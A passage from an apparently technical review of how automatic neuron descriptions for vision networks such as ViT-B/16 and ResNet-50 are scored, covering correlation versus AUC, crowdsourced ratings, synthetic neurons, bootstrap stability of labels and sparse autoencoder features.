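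SigLIP alone was about as accurate as 800 human ratings per description with the uniform prior. The main study collected 540 ratings per description, so its purely human scores are probably a little less accurate than SigLIP's. But the ten neurons had ImageNet classes as their concepts, and the researchers picked classes with little ambiguity. SigLIP may do worse on phrases such as "vibrant green elements in nature", one of the better descriptions in the study.

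### Scores for hidden units in ViT-B/16

The main study compared five describers on 100 hidden MLP units from layer 11 of ViT-B/16 and 100 channels of ResNet-50. The researchers had chosen these five with an automated test in which SigLIP supplied all the labels. Each description named a single concept, even for Linear Explanations, which normally returns a weighted sum of several. The table gives the average correlations for ViT-B/16.

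| Describer | SigLIP only | Majority vote | Raters, 5% prior | Raters, SigLIP prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.297 | 0.121 | 0.102 | 0.245 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.185 | 0.104 | 0.093 | 0.157 |
| MAIA | 0.150 | 0.072 | 0.056 | 0.126 |
| INVERT | 0.134 | 0.075 | 0.064 | 0.117 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.105 | 0.083 | 0.069 | 0.090 |

Two other describers scored too low in the automated test to qualify, Network Dissection with 0.034 and MILAN with 0.019.

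The last three columns use the same neurons, descriptions and ratings, but the average correlation for Linear Explanations more than doubles between the 5 per cent prior and SigLIP's. *Beyond Top Activations* colours individual descriptions red if their correlation is 0.10 or less and green if it is above 0.25. Changing how the ratings are pooled moves the average for Linear Explanations from just above the red band almost to the green one. Whether a description counts as a failure for scoring 0.10 therefore depends partly on the choice of statistical method.

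On the transformer, only the first two places in the ranking of describers are stable, although the researchers regard the order as fairly stable overall. MAIA comes last with the 5 per cent prior and third with SigLIP's, while Describe-and-Dissect moves from third to last. Linear Explanations' lead over CLIP-Dissect also depends on SigLIP's prior. The lead is 0.088 with that prior (p = 0.004), but 0.008 with the 5 per cent prior, which is less than half of its standard error (p = 0.43).

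Linear Explanations used SigLIP to choose its labels, so a test that also uses SigLIP may favour those labels. The prior for the human ratings came from a different version of SigLIP, but the automated test used the same version as Linear Explanations. This overlap doesn't explain the whole advantage, because a version of Linear Explanations that chose its labels from human annotations still reached 0.270 in the automated test, well ahead of CLIP-Dissect. The researchers think Linear Explanations did best because it alone tries to explain the whole range of activations. They suggest that MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect often gave overly specific labels because both concentrate on high activations, and that the quality of their labels also varied more.

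Raters agreed less about the transformer than about the convolutional network. Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.19 for ViT-B/16 and 0.27 for ResNet-50. In a validation test with 150 images for each of ten neurons, three of the researchers reached 0.77, while crowdworkers reached 0.40. If raters made more mistakes on the transformer's descriptions, its scores are underestimated by more than the convolutional network's. Vague descriptions could also have lowered agreement, since even skilled raters would disagree about them. MAIA sometimes returned "Undetermined Selectivity", and raters then had to select the photographs that contained it. This would be a fair answer for a neuron without a nameable concept, but it earns no credit in the test.

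The study covers only late layers of two ImageNet-trained networks. The researchers expect that Network Dissection would do better on early layers or scene classifiers, because its labels suit them. They also warn that non-expert raters may favour simple descriptions over ones that require specialist knowledge.

### Why AUC and correlation disagree

Zaigrajew and colleagues knew that AUC and MAD fail the sanity tests, so they also calculated correlations for LINE. Its labels for ViT-B/16 had an average AUC of 0.94 but an average correlation of 0.026 (printed as 0.26 in their table, which uses units of a tenth). Most of this gap arises because the concepts are rare. The correlation r is roughly the MAD multiplied by √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of images that show the concept. LINE's average MAD of 2.12 therefore gives an r of only about 0.07 for a concept as common as a single ImageNet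 class.

If activations with and without the concept follow normal distributions of equal width, the same numbers imply that, in a set of 50,000 images, about 21 of the 500 images in the top 1 per cent of activations (4 per cent) would show the concept. About five of the 20 images with the highest activations would show it. A person who looked at those 20 images would probably reject the label, even though images of the concept nearly always activate the neuron more than ordinary images do.

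At r = 0.07, the concept explains less than half a per cent of the neuron's variation. A correlation this low is good evidence that the label leaves out most of what the neuron does, even though, when the concept is rare, it doesn't show that the neuron ignores it.

A neuron can correlate highly with a rare concept. *Beyond Top Activations* found several hidden units in ViT-B/16 with correlations above 0.5, including neuron 2187, which seems to be active only on Alpine ibex and mountain goats. If this concept covers 50 of the 50,000 images, a correlation of 0.5 requires the neuron's mean activation on those 50 to be about 16 standard deviations higher than on the rest. A hidden unit can reach this difference because it can stay close to zero on almost every other image, which keeps its standard deviation small. An output coordinate that varies on every image is much less likely to reach it.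 This may help explain why correlations in the crowdsourced study were so much higher than those for LINE.

The formula predicts LINE's correlations only roughly. For ResNet-50, a MAD of 5.28 gives a correlation of 0.17, but Zaigrajew and colleagues report 0.081. One likely reason is that SigLIP's similarity scores, unlike yes-or-no labels, also vary among images that don't show the concept.

The choice of score can also reverse the ranking of two description methods. On two convolutional networks trained on scene photographs, LINE had a higher AUC than Describe-and-Dissect (0.93 against 0.85 on ResNet-18, and 0.94 against 0.84 on ResNet-50), but Describe-and-Dissect had a higher correlation (0.064 against 0.051 on ResNet-18, and 0.057 against 0.036 on ResNet-50).

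### Dependence on the image generator

Scores on tests that use generated images depend partly on the image generator. LINE's *CoSy* scores fell when LINE searched with a different generator, FLUX.1, while *CoSy* kept using Stable Diffusion XL. But Zaigrajew and colleagues found that the two versions of LINE did equally well on the correlation score, which uses no generated images.

The second version's lower score on *CoSy* therefore probably does not mean that its labels were worse. Describers apparently score higher when their image generator matches the test's. Those that work only from photographs, such as CLIP-Dissect, cannot get this benefit, so comparisons on *CoSy* probably understate the quality of their labels. But the match cannot explain all of LINE's lead, because LINE still led without it.

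In tests on ResNet-50, Zaigrajew and colleagues found that an older version of Stable Diffusion generated more photographic pictures, while Stable Diffusion XL and FLUX.1 generated more stylised ones, with a cinematic look in FLUX.1's case. A neuron that responds to texture or lighting could react to a picture's style as well as its subject, which could skew the test unless the control images come from the same generator.

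The problem grows when the images are unlike ordinary photographs. SIEVE, Ji and colleagues' method for selecting neurons and verifying their labels, did worse on satellite images. Zaigrajew and colleagues expect similar trouble for LINE in medical and satellite imaging, because good image generators and language models may not exist for these fields. If a generator draws "irrigated field" as a view from the ground, a neuron that detects irrigated fields from above may not respond, and the correct label will fail the test. The label could also fail because the neuron detects something else. Researchers could distinguish these cases by testing the neuron on real satellite photographs of irrigated fields. If the photographs activate the neuron and the generated pictures don't, the generator is at fault.

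### When an edit goes wrong

Removing the described object from a real photograph avoids many of these problems, but only if the edit works. In their ResNet-50 experiment, Zaigrajew and colleagues could not tell whether the label was wrong or the edit was bad when edits failed.

The two kinds of editing error have opposite effects. If the editor leaves part of a steam train in the picture, the neuron may stay active, making a correct label appear wrong. If the editor blurs the whole photograph, the activation may drop even though the neuron never responded to the train, making a wrong label appear correct. A person or another model can easily catch the first error by looking for the object in the edited picture. To catch the second, a researcher can ask the editor to return the photograph unchanged. Any drop in activation must then come from the editing process.

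### Faulty tests also flatter descriptions

The main reply to this view is that repairing the tests would turn some failures into successes but would also expose poor descriptions that the present tests accept. MAIA's labels may be an example. In MAIA's own evaluation, which compared average activations on generated images, it beat MILAN in every layer of DINO and seemed to rival human experts in some. In the crowdsourced study of ViT-B/16, its labels had the lowest correlation of the five describers when only the raters' judgements counted. The two studies used different networks and neurons, so their results do not directly contradict each other, but a test based on mean activations could not have detected labels that were too specific.

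Errors in the test also cannot easily explain why describers score so differently on the same layer. In the automated test on ViT-B/16, where SigLIP judged every label, MILAN scored 0.019 and Linear Explanations 0.297. SigLIP's errors affect both scores and may favour Linear Explanations, but the version of Linear Explanations that used human annotations was almost as far ahead of MILAN, so most of the gap must come from the labels.

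Rater errors also do not account for all of the low scores. The automated test uses no raters, and its best average for single concepts was still below 0.3. When Linear Explanations could combine several concepts, the average rose to 0.35, which corresponds to explaining about 12 per cent of the variation in activation. SigLIP also makes mistakes, so the true figure may be higher. But even the best descriptions probably leave a large part of the activation unexplained for the average hidden unit in this layer.

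Some evidence also suggests that correlation measures something useful despite its faults. *Beyond Top Activations* tested whether descriptions of ResNet-50 channels can help someone find a detector for a class that the network never learned. For each class in three other image collections, the researchers picked the channel whose description was closest in meaning to the class name and measured how well that channel detected the class.

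| Describer | CIFAR-10, AUC | CIFAR-100, AUC | Places365, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.787 | 0.746 | 0.727 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.763 | 0.727 | 0.726 |
| INVERT | 0.751 | 0.733 | 0.679 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.697 | 0.723 | 0.692 |

Linear Explanations, which had the highest correlations, also came first here, although its lead on Places365 was only 0.001. The researchers did not repeat the experiment on the transformer.

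## Neurons with a known concept and repeated labelling

Researchers can test the three explanations of failed descriptions on neurons whose concept they already know. If descriptions fail mainly because neurons lack a nameable concept, describers should do well on these neurons. If the describers still do badly, the describer or the test is at fault. Researchers can also repeat the labelling with different images. A neuron with one clear concept should keep its label, while a neuron without one will probably get a new label each time.

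### Class neurons in the final layer

A network trained on ImageNet ends with 1,000 output neurons, one for each class. In ViT-B/16, each is a weighted sum of the class token's 768 final coordinates. Training raises its value on photographs of its class and lowers it on photographs of other classes, so researchers treat the class name as the correct description. To compare a describer's label with the class name, *CLIP-Dissect* turns both into vectors and calculates their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical texts. It does this once with CLIP's text network and once with mpnet, a model for comparing sentences.

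Ji and colleagues report both scores for ViT-B/16. Their comparison includes FALCON, the describer that relies on crops, and WWW, a 2024 describer that also uses where in the image a neuron is active and how much the neuron contributes to predictions. The mpnet scores below are truncated to two decimals.

| Describer | Source of words | CLIP similarity | mpnet similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| FALCON | LAION-400M captions | 0.711 | 0.22 |
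| Describe-and-Dissect | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.746 | 0.43 |
| WWW | Broden | 0.746 | 0.42 |
| WWW | 3,000 common words | 0.751 | 0.43 |
| CLIP-Dissect | Broden | 0.765 | 0.45 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 3,000 common words | 0.754 | 0.44 |
| SIEVE | Broden | 0.774 | 0.44 |
| SIEVE | 3,000 common words | 0.786 | 0.43 |

CLIP similarity hardly separates good labels from bad ones, since FALCON scores 0.71 on it but only 0.22 with mpnet. Ji and colleagues write that SIEVE beats the other methods on both scores, but on the transformer it leads only on CLIP similarity, and CLIP-Dissect scores slightly higher with mpnet.

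Even the best mpnet scores look low for neurons with a known answer. Much of the shortfall is probably because the word lists lack most of ImageNet's class names, as with CLIP-Dissect on ResNet-50. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* excluded describers with fixed lists from its own test on output neurons because a list that may include the answer gives them an unfair advantage.

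The describers did about as well on the transformer's output neurons as on those of ResNet-50. But in *CoSy*, CLIP-Dissect scored much lower on the hidden neurons of ViT-B/16 than on those of ResNet-50. So the drop doesn't come from a general inability to work with this transformer. Either its hidden neurons are harder to name, or the describers have a problem that appears only on hidden neurons.

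A describer can also fail on neurons that certainly have a concept. *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery* (2024) tested the first 100 output neurons of ResNet-50, each of which corresponds to a named class. FALCON found a concept in only 11 of them, while the paper's own describer interpreted all but one. A researcher with only FALCON's results might have wrongly concluded that the other 89 had no nameable concept.

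### Why success may not carry over to hidden layers

Ji and colleagues point out that similarity to class names cannot show whether descriptions of hidden neurons are accurate. *Beyond Top Activations* also warns that different describers may have an advantage on different types of neurons. An output neuron is close to the easiest type to describe. It has one value per image, so nobody has to choose a pooling method. Its concept is at the positive end of its activation range, has an English name and appears in 50 validation photographs. A hidden neuron may lack one or more of these advantages.

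Some faults also don't show up on output neurons. These neurons have no activation map, so *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery* could not run MILAN on them. A describer with faulty cropping code for transformers could therefore name every class correctly and still fail on hidden neurons.

Assuming that a describer succeeds as often on hidden neurons as on class neurons can lead to badly wrong conclusions. Suppose that 20 per cent of hidden neurons have no nameable concept, and that a describer succeeds on 99 per cent of class neurons. If it also succeeded on 99 per cent of the hidden neurons that have a concept, there would be a 96 per cent chance that a hidden neuron it failed to describe has none. If it succeeded on only 60 per cent of them, the chance would be 38 per cent.

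The class name also describes what an output neuron was trained to detect, which may differ from what it learned. Rott Shaham and colleagues had MAIA look for images that an output neuron of ResNet-152, a convolutional network, scored low even though they showed the neuron's class. MAIA found that some neurons responded clearly more strongly to certain members of their class, but it found no such difference for others, such as the neuron for "flagpole". Before using an output neuron as a control, a researcher should check with labelled photographs that it separates its class from the rest.

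### MAIA's synthetic neurons

Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by building a neuron themselves. To test MAIA, Rott Shaham and colleagues wrote programs that behave like neurons, each taking an image and returning an activation and a highlighted region. They took the concepts from MILANNOTATIONS, so that the synthetic neurons would resemble what people had seen in real ones. Each program works as follows:

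1. Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects from a text description, draws boxes around anything that matches the neuron's concept. (It is a different model from the DINO transformer.) The program discards boxes below a score of 0.3 for the box or 0.25 for the match with the text.
2. SAM, a model that outlines objects, traces the object in each box.
3. The program merges the outlines and widens them slightly, so that they look like a neuron's activation map. The detector's similarity score serves as the activation.

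There are three kinds of synthetic neuron:

| Kind | Number | Example | When it is active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monosemantic | 45 | stripes | The image shows the concept |
| Polysemantic | 24 | dog or car | The image shows either concept |
| Conditional | 19 | dog, if there is a leash | The image shows the first concept and also the second |

If both of a polysemantic neuron's concepts are present, its activation is the mean of their scores. The numbers come from the paper's list and add up to 88, although its text gives the total as 85.

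MAIA and MILAN described all the neurons, and human experts described a quarter of them using MAIA's tools. Crowdworkers then saw the true label with two descriptions and chose the one that better matched the label. For a "tail" neuron, for example, they might choose between "fluffy and textured animal tails" and "circular objects and animals".

| Comparison | Share of choices for the first |
|---|---|
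| MAIA against MILAN | 73% |
| MAIA against human experts | 53% |
| Human experts against MILAN | 83% |

MILAN's losses can't be due to neurons lacking a concept, since every neuron had one. The comparison between MAIA and the experts is less clear than the paper's confidence interval suggests. The 95 per cent interval for the 53 per cent is only ±0.1 percentage points, which would require almost a million independent choices. Ten judges made each comparison. If that means ten choices for each of about 21 neurons, the interval should be about ±7 points, and the result is compatible with no difference.

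Choosing between two descriptions also doesn't show how often either was right. Rott Shaham and colleagues therefore repeated their prediction test on the synthetic neurons and found that MAIA's descriptions predicted activations better than MILAN's and about as well as the experts'. This test can penalise an incomplete label. If a neuron responds to trains or dogs and a describer returns only "trains", the neutral images may include a picture of a dog, which will activate the neuron.

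Synthetic neurons are probably easier to describe than real ones. The researchers checked by hand that the detector could find every concept, which limited them to simple concepts. They could not imitate a neuron that detects edges, or one that responds to the spoke-like pattern shared by flower petals and bicycle wheels. The synthetic neurons' activations are also never negative, so these results provide little evidence about how well describers perform on a transformer's output coordinates.

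### Separating the describer from the test

When a researcher knows the correct description of a neuron, they can score it alongside the describer's label. If the correct description scores high and the label scores low, the describer made a mistake. If the correct description scores low, the problem is with the test. Neither result shows a fault in the neuron. *CoSy* made this comparison possible for ViT-B/16's output neurons by showing that true class names had an average AUC of 0.99, so a label that scores near chance on one of these neurons is almost certainly the describer's mistake.

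If a describer succeeds on the controls, its later failure on other neurons is more informative only if the controls resemble those neurons. For output coordinates, a researcher could build synthetic neurons with negative values, several concepts and a constant offset, and check whether the describer still finds the concepts.

### Faithfulness and the choice of images

Controls with known answers don't show whether a hidden neuron's label would stay the same with different images. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide this problem into faithfulness and stability. A description is faithful if it captures what the neuron does, and stable if the describer returns the same concept with different probe sets.

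To make faithfulness measurable, they compare labelling with training. Training searches for a network that matches labels supplied by people, while labelling searches for a concept that matches a neuron in a fixed network. In both cases, a match found on one set of images may not hold for others. A concept is therefore faithful if its similarity to the neuron, measured by AUC, IoU or any other score, is high over all images of the relevant kind and not only over the probe set.

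Their first guarantee limits the difference between a concept's score on the probe set and its true score. It assumes that the list of concepts is finite and that the probe images are independent random draws from the images the researcher cares about. With probability at least 1 − δ, the difference is no larger than r for every concept on the list at once. If the score is accuracy, the share of images on which the neuron and the concept agree, then

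r = √(ln(2|C| ÷ δ) ÷ 2n)

where n is the number of probe images and |C| the number of concepts. For AUC, the margin also depends on ρ, the share of probe images that show the concept:

r = √(ln(2|C| ÷ δ) ÷ (2ρ(1 − ρ)n))

It follows that the true score of the describer's chosen concept is at most 2r below that of the best concept on the list.

With 50,000 images, 1,000 concepts and δ = 0.05, the error bound r is 0.01 for accuracy. For AUC, it is 0.03 if a tenth of the images show the concept, but 0.33 if only one in a thousand does, as with a single ImageNet class. In that case, a measured AUC of 0.90 would guarantee only that the true AUC is at least 0.57. These are worst-case bounds, and the actual error is usually much smaller.

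In simulations, Yan and colleagues confirmed that the error for AUC shrinks slowly when the concept is rare. Accuracy needed the fewest images, but it is a poor score for rare concepts because it barely distinguishes a matching concept from an unrelated one. In their simulation of a rare concept, the neuron was active on 5 per cent of images, the concept appeared in 0.1 per cent, and 90 per cent of the concept images activated the neuron. The accuracy was 0.951, and an unrelated concept that was equally rare would have scored 0.949.

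The theory also assumes the concept labels are correct. If raters or SigLIP mislabel the images, a larger probe set makes the score more precise but doesn't correct the resulting error.

Yan and colleagues also varied the number of probe images, from 100 to 50,000, that CLIP-Dissect used to label channels of ResNet-50. One channel's label changed between "merchandising", "slogan" and "signage", and another's between "python", "sculpture" and "reptiles". They conclude from examples like these that labels become more accurate with more images.

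### A set of concepts from repeated labelling

To measure stability, Yan and colleagues use the bootstrap, a standard statistical method that imitates new samples by drawing repeatedly from the one available:

1. Draw images at random from the probe set until the new set is as large as the original. An image can appear several times or not at all.
2. Run the describer on the new set and record the concept it returns.
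3. Repeat this K times and count how often each concept appears.
4. Starting with the most frequent concept, add concepts to a set until together they account for at least t of the runs.

They used K = 100 and t = 95. If the describer returned "dog" 60 times, "terrier" 25 times, "fur" 12 times and "grass" 3 times, the set would contain the first three, which account for 97 of the 100 runs.

A second guarantee gives a minimum probability that this set contains the right concept. It assumes that the right concept is on the list and that its true score exceeds every other concept's by at least some gap Δ. If the set leaves out the right concept, at most 5 of the 100 runs returned it, which is very unlikely if each run has a good chance of finding it.

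That chance depends on the gap, Δ. With accuracy as the metric, 50,000 images and 1,000 concepts, the probability of an error in a single run is at most 9 per cent under the theory if Δ is 0.02. If Δ is 0.01, the theory provides no limit. The two rare concepts in the simulation differed by less than 0.002. Near-synonyms such as "dog" and "canine" would also have almost no gap, so the guarantee would not apply, even though either label might be good.

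The proof also assumes the main point in dispute, that the right concept is on the list. Anyone who thinks that a neuron encodes no nameable concept will deny this, and the procedure returns a set whether or not it is true. The proof also treats the runs as independent, although they all draw on the same photographs. If every shark in the probe set swims in blue water, so will every shark in the resampled sets, and the describer may return "shark" 100 times for a neuron that responds to the water. The bootstrap shows how much a label depends on which images happen to be drawn from a collection. Testing whether the label depends on the type of photograph requires a different collection. The convolutional unit that was labelled a "pool table" detector on one collection and an "airplane" detector on another might have had a stable label on each.

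Most of the experiments used ResNet-50. An appendix adds the last encoder layer of ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-Base, a newer convolutional network. To run Network Dissection on the transformer, the researchers arranged its patch values in a grid. The table shows how often the most frequent concept appeared, and how many concepts it took on average to cover 90 per cent of the runs.

| Network | CLIP-Dissect, top concept | Concepts needed | Network Dissection, top concept | Concepts needed |
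|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 66.9% | 3.11 | 79.2% | 2.08 |
| ViT-B/16 | 51.2% | 5.93 | 91.3% | 1.34 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 53.7% | 5.61 | 27.8% | 6.99 |

On the transformer, CLIP-Dissect returned its most frequent label in only about half of the runs. A single CLIP-Dissect label for a ViT-B/16 neuron therefore depends partly on which images were in the probe set. This dependence alone could explain some failed descriptions.

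Network Dissection's labels were more stable on ViT-B/16 than on either convolutional network, but there is little reason to think they are right. In the automated test in *Beyond Top Activations*, its labels for other neurons in ViT-B/16 scored far below CLIP-Dissect's. Labels that change between runs are a reason for doubt, but a method can also be consistently wrong, as it would be if it labelled every neuron "sky".

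Each repeat of the labelling takes little time if the describer can reuse the network's activations. For CLIP-Dissect on ConvNeXt-Base, 100 runs added only about 30 per cent to the total time with Broden's 1,198 concepts. With 20,000 words, the repeated runs took longer than computing the activations. LINE would have to generate new images each time, so ten runs for one ViT-B/16 neuron would take over an hour.

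### Diagnosing a description that scores at chance

Suppose that CLIP-Dissect uses 50,000 ImageNet training photographs to label a neuron, one output coordinate of ViT-B/16, as "lighthouse". A researcher generates 50 pictures of lighthouses, averages the neuron's values over each picture's patches, and gets an AUC of 0.52 and a MAD of 0.07, both at chance. This invented example shows how to find the source of a failure, starting with the easiest checks.

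The researcher first checks whether the description scored at chance because CLIP-Dissect used the class token to get one activation per image, while the test averaged over patches. The AUC is still near chance with the class token (0.53) and with the maximum over patches (0.49). An AUC of 0.95 with the class token would have meant that the description was right and the test's pooling was wrong. The activations also vary no more on lighthouse pictures than on control images, so it is unlikely that some lighthouse pictures raise the activation while others lower it. Flipping the sign would only change the AUC from 0.53 to 0.47, so the sign can't explain the chance score. The sign may explain why CLIP-Dissect missed the neuron's concept, because CLIP-Dissect looked only at the positive end of the activations.

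Next, the researcher checks the generated pictures, since Stable Diffusion doesn't always produce what the prompt describes. Of the 50 pictures, 47 clearly show a lighthouse. ImageNet also has a lighthouse class, so the network's output neuron for that class can serve as a control. That neuron has an AUC of 0.99 on the same pictures, which means the network recognises them as lighthouses. If the AUC had been at chance, the likely cause would be the pictures or the code that feeds them to the network.

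The third check uses a second measure and real photographs. The researcher chooses correlation, because it passed the sanity tests, and calculates it on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. CLIP-Dissect did not use these images, so the check follows Oikarinen and colleagues' advice to test a description on different images from those used to write it. The correlation is 0.003. For an unrelated neuron, the correlation would vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.0045. A MAD of 2 on the 50 lighthouse photographs would give a correlation of about 0.06. If the photographs had scored well and the generated pictures had not, the neuron might be sensitive to the pictures' style. Both kinds of image give the same result, so a faulty test is no longer a plausible explanation, and the researcher can reject "lighthouse".

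This result still doesn't count against the neuron, because CLIP-Dissect can miss a concept that another method finds. Zaigrajew and colleagues show a ViT-B/16 neuron for which CLIP-Dissect's label, "axle", had an AUC of 0.60 and LINE's had at least 0.95. The researcher therefore runs LINE, which doesn't share CLIP-Dissect's word list, on the neuron and again with its sign flipped. A label with an AUC of 0.95 would show that CLIP-Dissect had missed the concept. LINE returns "harmonica" and "quilt", which score 0.72 and 0.70 on newly generated pictures. Its labels average 0.97 on output neurons and 0.71 on random directions in the same layer. LINE evidently works on this network, but its labels for this neuron are no better than those for a random direction.

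Finally, the researcher repeats the labelling on new images. In 100 bootstrap runs, CLIP-Dissect returns "lighthouse" 12 times, and it takes 38 words to cover 90 of the runs, compared with an average of about six for this network. Most of the words change again with photographs from Places365. If the runs had alternated between "lighthouse", "pier" and "sailboat", the researcher could have tested "coast" as a broader description. If nearly all of them had returned "lighthouse", the describer would probably have been making the same error each time, perhaps because of something else in the lighthouse photographs, and more photographs of the same kind would not have helped.

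The researcher can report that they found no concept only after these checks. They have ruled out the pooling, the generated pictures and an unlucky choice of probe images as reasons why "lighthouse" failed. The neuron is also unlikely to have one dominant concept that either describer could name. It may still respond to several unrelated things, to a pattern that neither describer can put into words, or to something inside the network that has little to do with the content of the image. To decide between these, the researcher would need to allow several labels, ask human experts to experiment on the neuron, or change its activation and measure the effect on later layers.

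## Whether the single neuron is the right unit to describe

Even if no label fits a neuron, its layer may still represent nameable concepts. Suppose a layer has two neurons, whose activations are (1, 1) for a photograph of a dog and (1, −1) for a photograph of a clock. The first neuron is equally active for both, so neither "dog" nor "clock" describes it well. But half the sum of the activations is 1 for the dog and 0 for the clock, and half their difference is 0 for the dog and 1 for the clock. The layer separates the two concepts perfectly, along directions that don't correspond to single neurons. If this is common, better describers will help only a little, and researchers should describe directions instead.

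To test this, a researcher must change only the unit and keep the network, the describer and the evaluation the same. Two studies come close, and both used sparse autoencoders to find the directions.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that learns to copy a layer's activations while using only a few active features at a time. With v for the layer's vector, it computes

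z = σ(W_enc(v − b)), copy of v = W_dec z + b

Here z is the list of feature activations, and σ is a function such as the ReLU that sets many of them to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction that one feature adds to the copy. In the simplest design, training minimises

(squared error of the copy) + λ × (sum of the feature activations)

The second term penalizes every active feature, so the loss is lower when a pattern that recurs across many images has its own feature. In the example above, those features would be the dog direction and the clock direction. The list z can be much longer than v, so it can represent more concepts than the layer has coordinates. Other designs replace the penalty with a rule that keeps only the K largest activations.

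### Coordinates and sparse features in CLIP

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, compared neurons with sparse autoencoder features in a large CLIP vision transformer. The neurons were coordinates of the class token after several layers and of the final image vector. The researchers measured how much the images that activate a unit resemble one another, which they call the monosemanticity score (MS), but did not score text labels.

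To calculate it, they rescale a unit's activations to run from 0 to 1 and use DINOv2, a separate vision transformer, to measure the similarity s of every pair of images. With aₙ and aₘ for the rescaled activations on two images,

MS = Σ aₙ aₘ sₙₘ ÷ Σ aₙ aₘ

where the sums run over all pairs of different images. The paper's printed formula divides by the number of pairs instead. A unit that is active on few images could then never score close to 1, as many of the paper's features do, so the researchers probably divided by the weights.

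The 768 coordinates of the final vector had an average MS of 0.0135. The features of an autoencoder averaged 0.16, and the best reached 0.82. About 90 per cent of the features scored higher than the coordinates did. The autoencoder also had 768 features, so a larger number of features cannot explain the improvement.

### How sparsity changes the score

The comparison is biased against the coordinates because rescaling affects the two kinds of unit differently. A sparse feature is zero on most images, so those images have no weight in the average. A coordinate with a bell-shaped distribution usually has a value near the middle of its range, so after rescaling nearly every image has an activation of about 0.5. Its MS is then close to the average similarity of all pairs of images, regardless of what its top images show.

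Suppose that 20 of 1,000 images show parrots. Any two parrot images have a similarity of 0.8, and all other pairs have 0.01. Two units are both highest on the parrots:

| | Sparse feature | Coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Activation on parrots | 1 | 1 |
| Activation on other images | 0 | about 0.5 |
| MS, dividing by the weights | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| MS, dividing by the number of pairs | 0.0003 | 0.003 |

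A person shown the top 20 images for each unit would see the same parrots, yet the feature's score is about 70 times as high. The coordinates in CLIP fit this example. Their scores had a standard deviation of only 0.0002, which would be strange if the score depended on what each coordinate responds to. When Pach and colleagues measured similarity with a smaller CLIP network instead of DINOv2, the coordinates' scores were again nearly identical, at about 0.48, and the features' scores averaged around 0.6.

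The score also rises as fewer features are active:

| Active features per image | Variance that the copy preserves | Average MS |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 0.37 |
| 10 | 61% | 0.19 |
| 20 | 67% | 0.16 |
| 50 | 75% | 0.07 |
| No autoencoder | 100% | 0.01 |

This pattern fits the idea that sparsity separates concepts, but it would also appear if being active on few images were enough to raise a unit's score. In the widest autoencoders, with 64 times as many features as coordinates, some features scored as low as −0.12. An average similarity that low is possible only if about nine images or fewer account for most of the weight in the average. The best features in those autoencoders scored 1.00, perhaps because they were active on a few near-duplicate photographs.

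A user study avoids part of this problem because it used only each unit's 16 most activating images. People compared the images for two units and chose the set that looked more similar and focused on one thing. Across 1,000 pairs, their choices agreed with the MS in about 79 per cent of cases, and in more than 90 per cent when the two scores were far apart. This supports the MS as a rough guide to what people see. The units included both coordinates and sparse features, but the published averages combine all the pairs, so they do not show how often people preferred a sparse feature to a coordinate.

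### The same describer on both kinds of unit

Chiaburu and colleagues made the more direct comparison in September 2026. They ran their describer on a DINO transformer with bird photographs, once on features from a plain sparse autoencoder and once on the raw coordinates. They again scored each description by the correlation between the actual activations and those a language model predicted from the description. They also calculated the MS.

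| Layer | Correlation, features | Correlation, coordinates | MS, features | MS, coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.050 | 0.060 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.045 | 0.061 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.055 | 0.061 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.061 | 0.061 |

The features score higher on correlation in three layers and tie in the fourth, but the coordinates have the higher MS almost everywhere, the opposite of what Pach and colleagues found. The likely reason is that Chiaburu and colleagues' formula divides by the number of pairs, which lowers a unit's score when it is inactive, as in the last row of the parrot example. They tested three types of autoencoder on nine combinations of network and image collection, and in all nine the type with the most active features had the highest MS and the type with the fewest had the lowest. So neither study's MS can show which unit is better, because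 density raises MS under Chiaburu and colleagues' formula and lowers it under Pach and colleagues'.

The correlations are more informative, but only the final layer allows a reasonable comparison, because more than half of the selected coordinates in the other layers had no defined score. Even in the final layer, the comparison favours the features. Turning negative activations into zeros does not affect a feature but can remove half of a coordinate's range. The researchers also kept the 200 units with the highest average activation in each case, which is fewer than 2 per cent of the 12,288 features but more than half of DINO's 384 coordinates.

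The highest-scoring autoencoder was also hardly sparse, with about half of its features active at any patch. A second type, which allowed 20 per cent of features to be active, scored 0.16 on the same network and photographs, well below the raw coordinates. A third, with under 1 per cent active, scored 0.35. So an autoencoder can make a layer easier or harder to describe, and its sparsity alone doesn't predict which.

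The difference between 0.28 and 0.35 is also small compared with the effect of changing the language model. Replacing a 2-billion-parameter model with a 12-billion-parameter one from the same family raised the correlation from 0.20 to 0.35 on the plain autoencoder's features. The model both wrote and tested the descriptions, so either role could explain the improvement. Randomly shuffling the captions lowered the correlation to about −0.01. The coordinates' correlation of 0.28 is far higher, so many of them do respond to something that a sentence can partly capture.

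Chiaburu and colleagues checked their score against people's predictions and found a correlation of 0.62, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.13 to 0.87. The check covered only 14 images and two sparse features, "branches" and "water", and included no raw coordinates. They conclude that the usual measures of sparse features disagree with one another and that none of them alone can establish that the features are interpretable.

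### Describing a neuron by its effect

Both studies describe a unit by the images that activate it. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, instead describe a neuron by what it adds to the network's output. They worked mainly with ViT-B/32, a CLIP transformer with 32-pixel patches, and defined neurons as hidden MLP units after the GELU.

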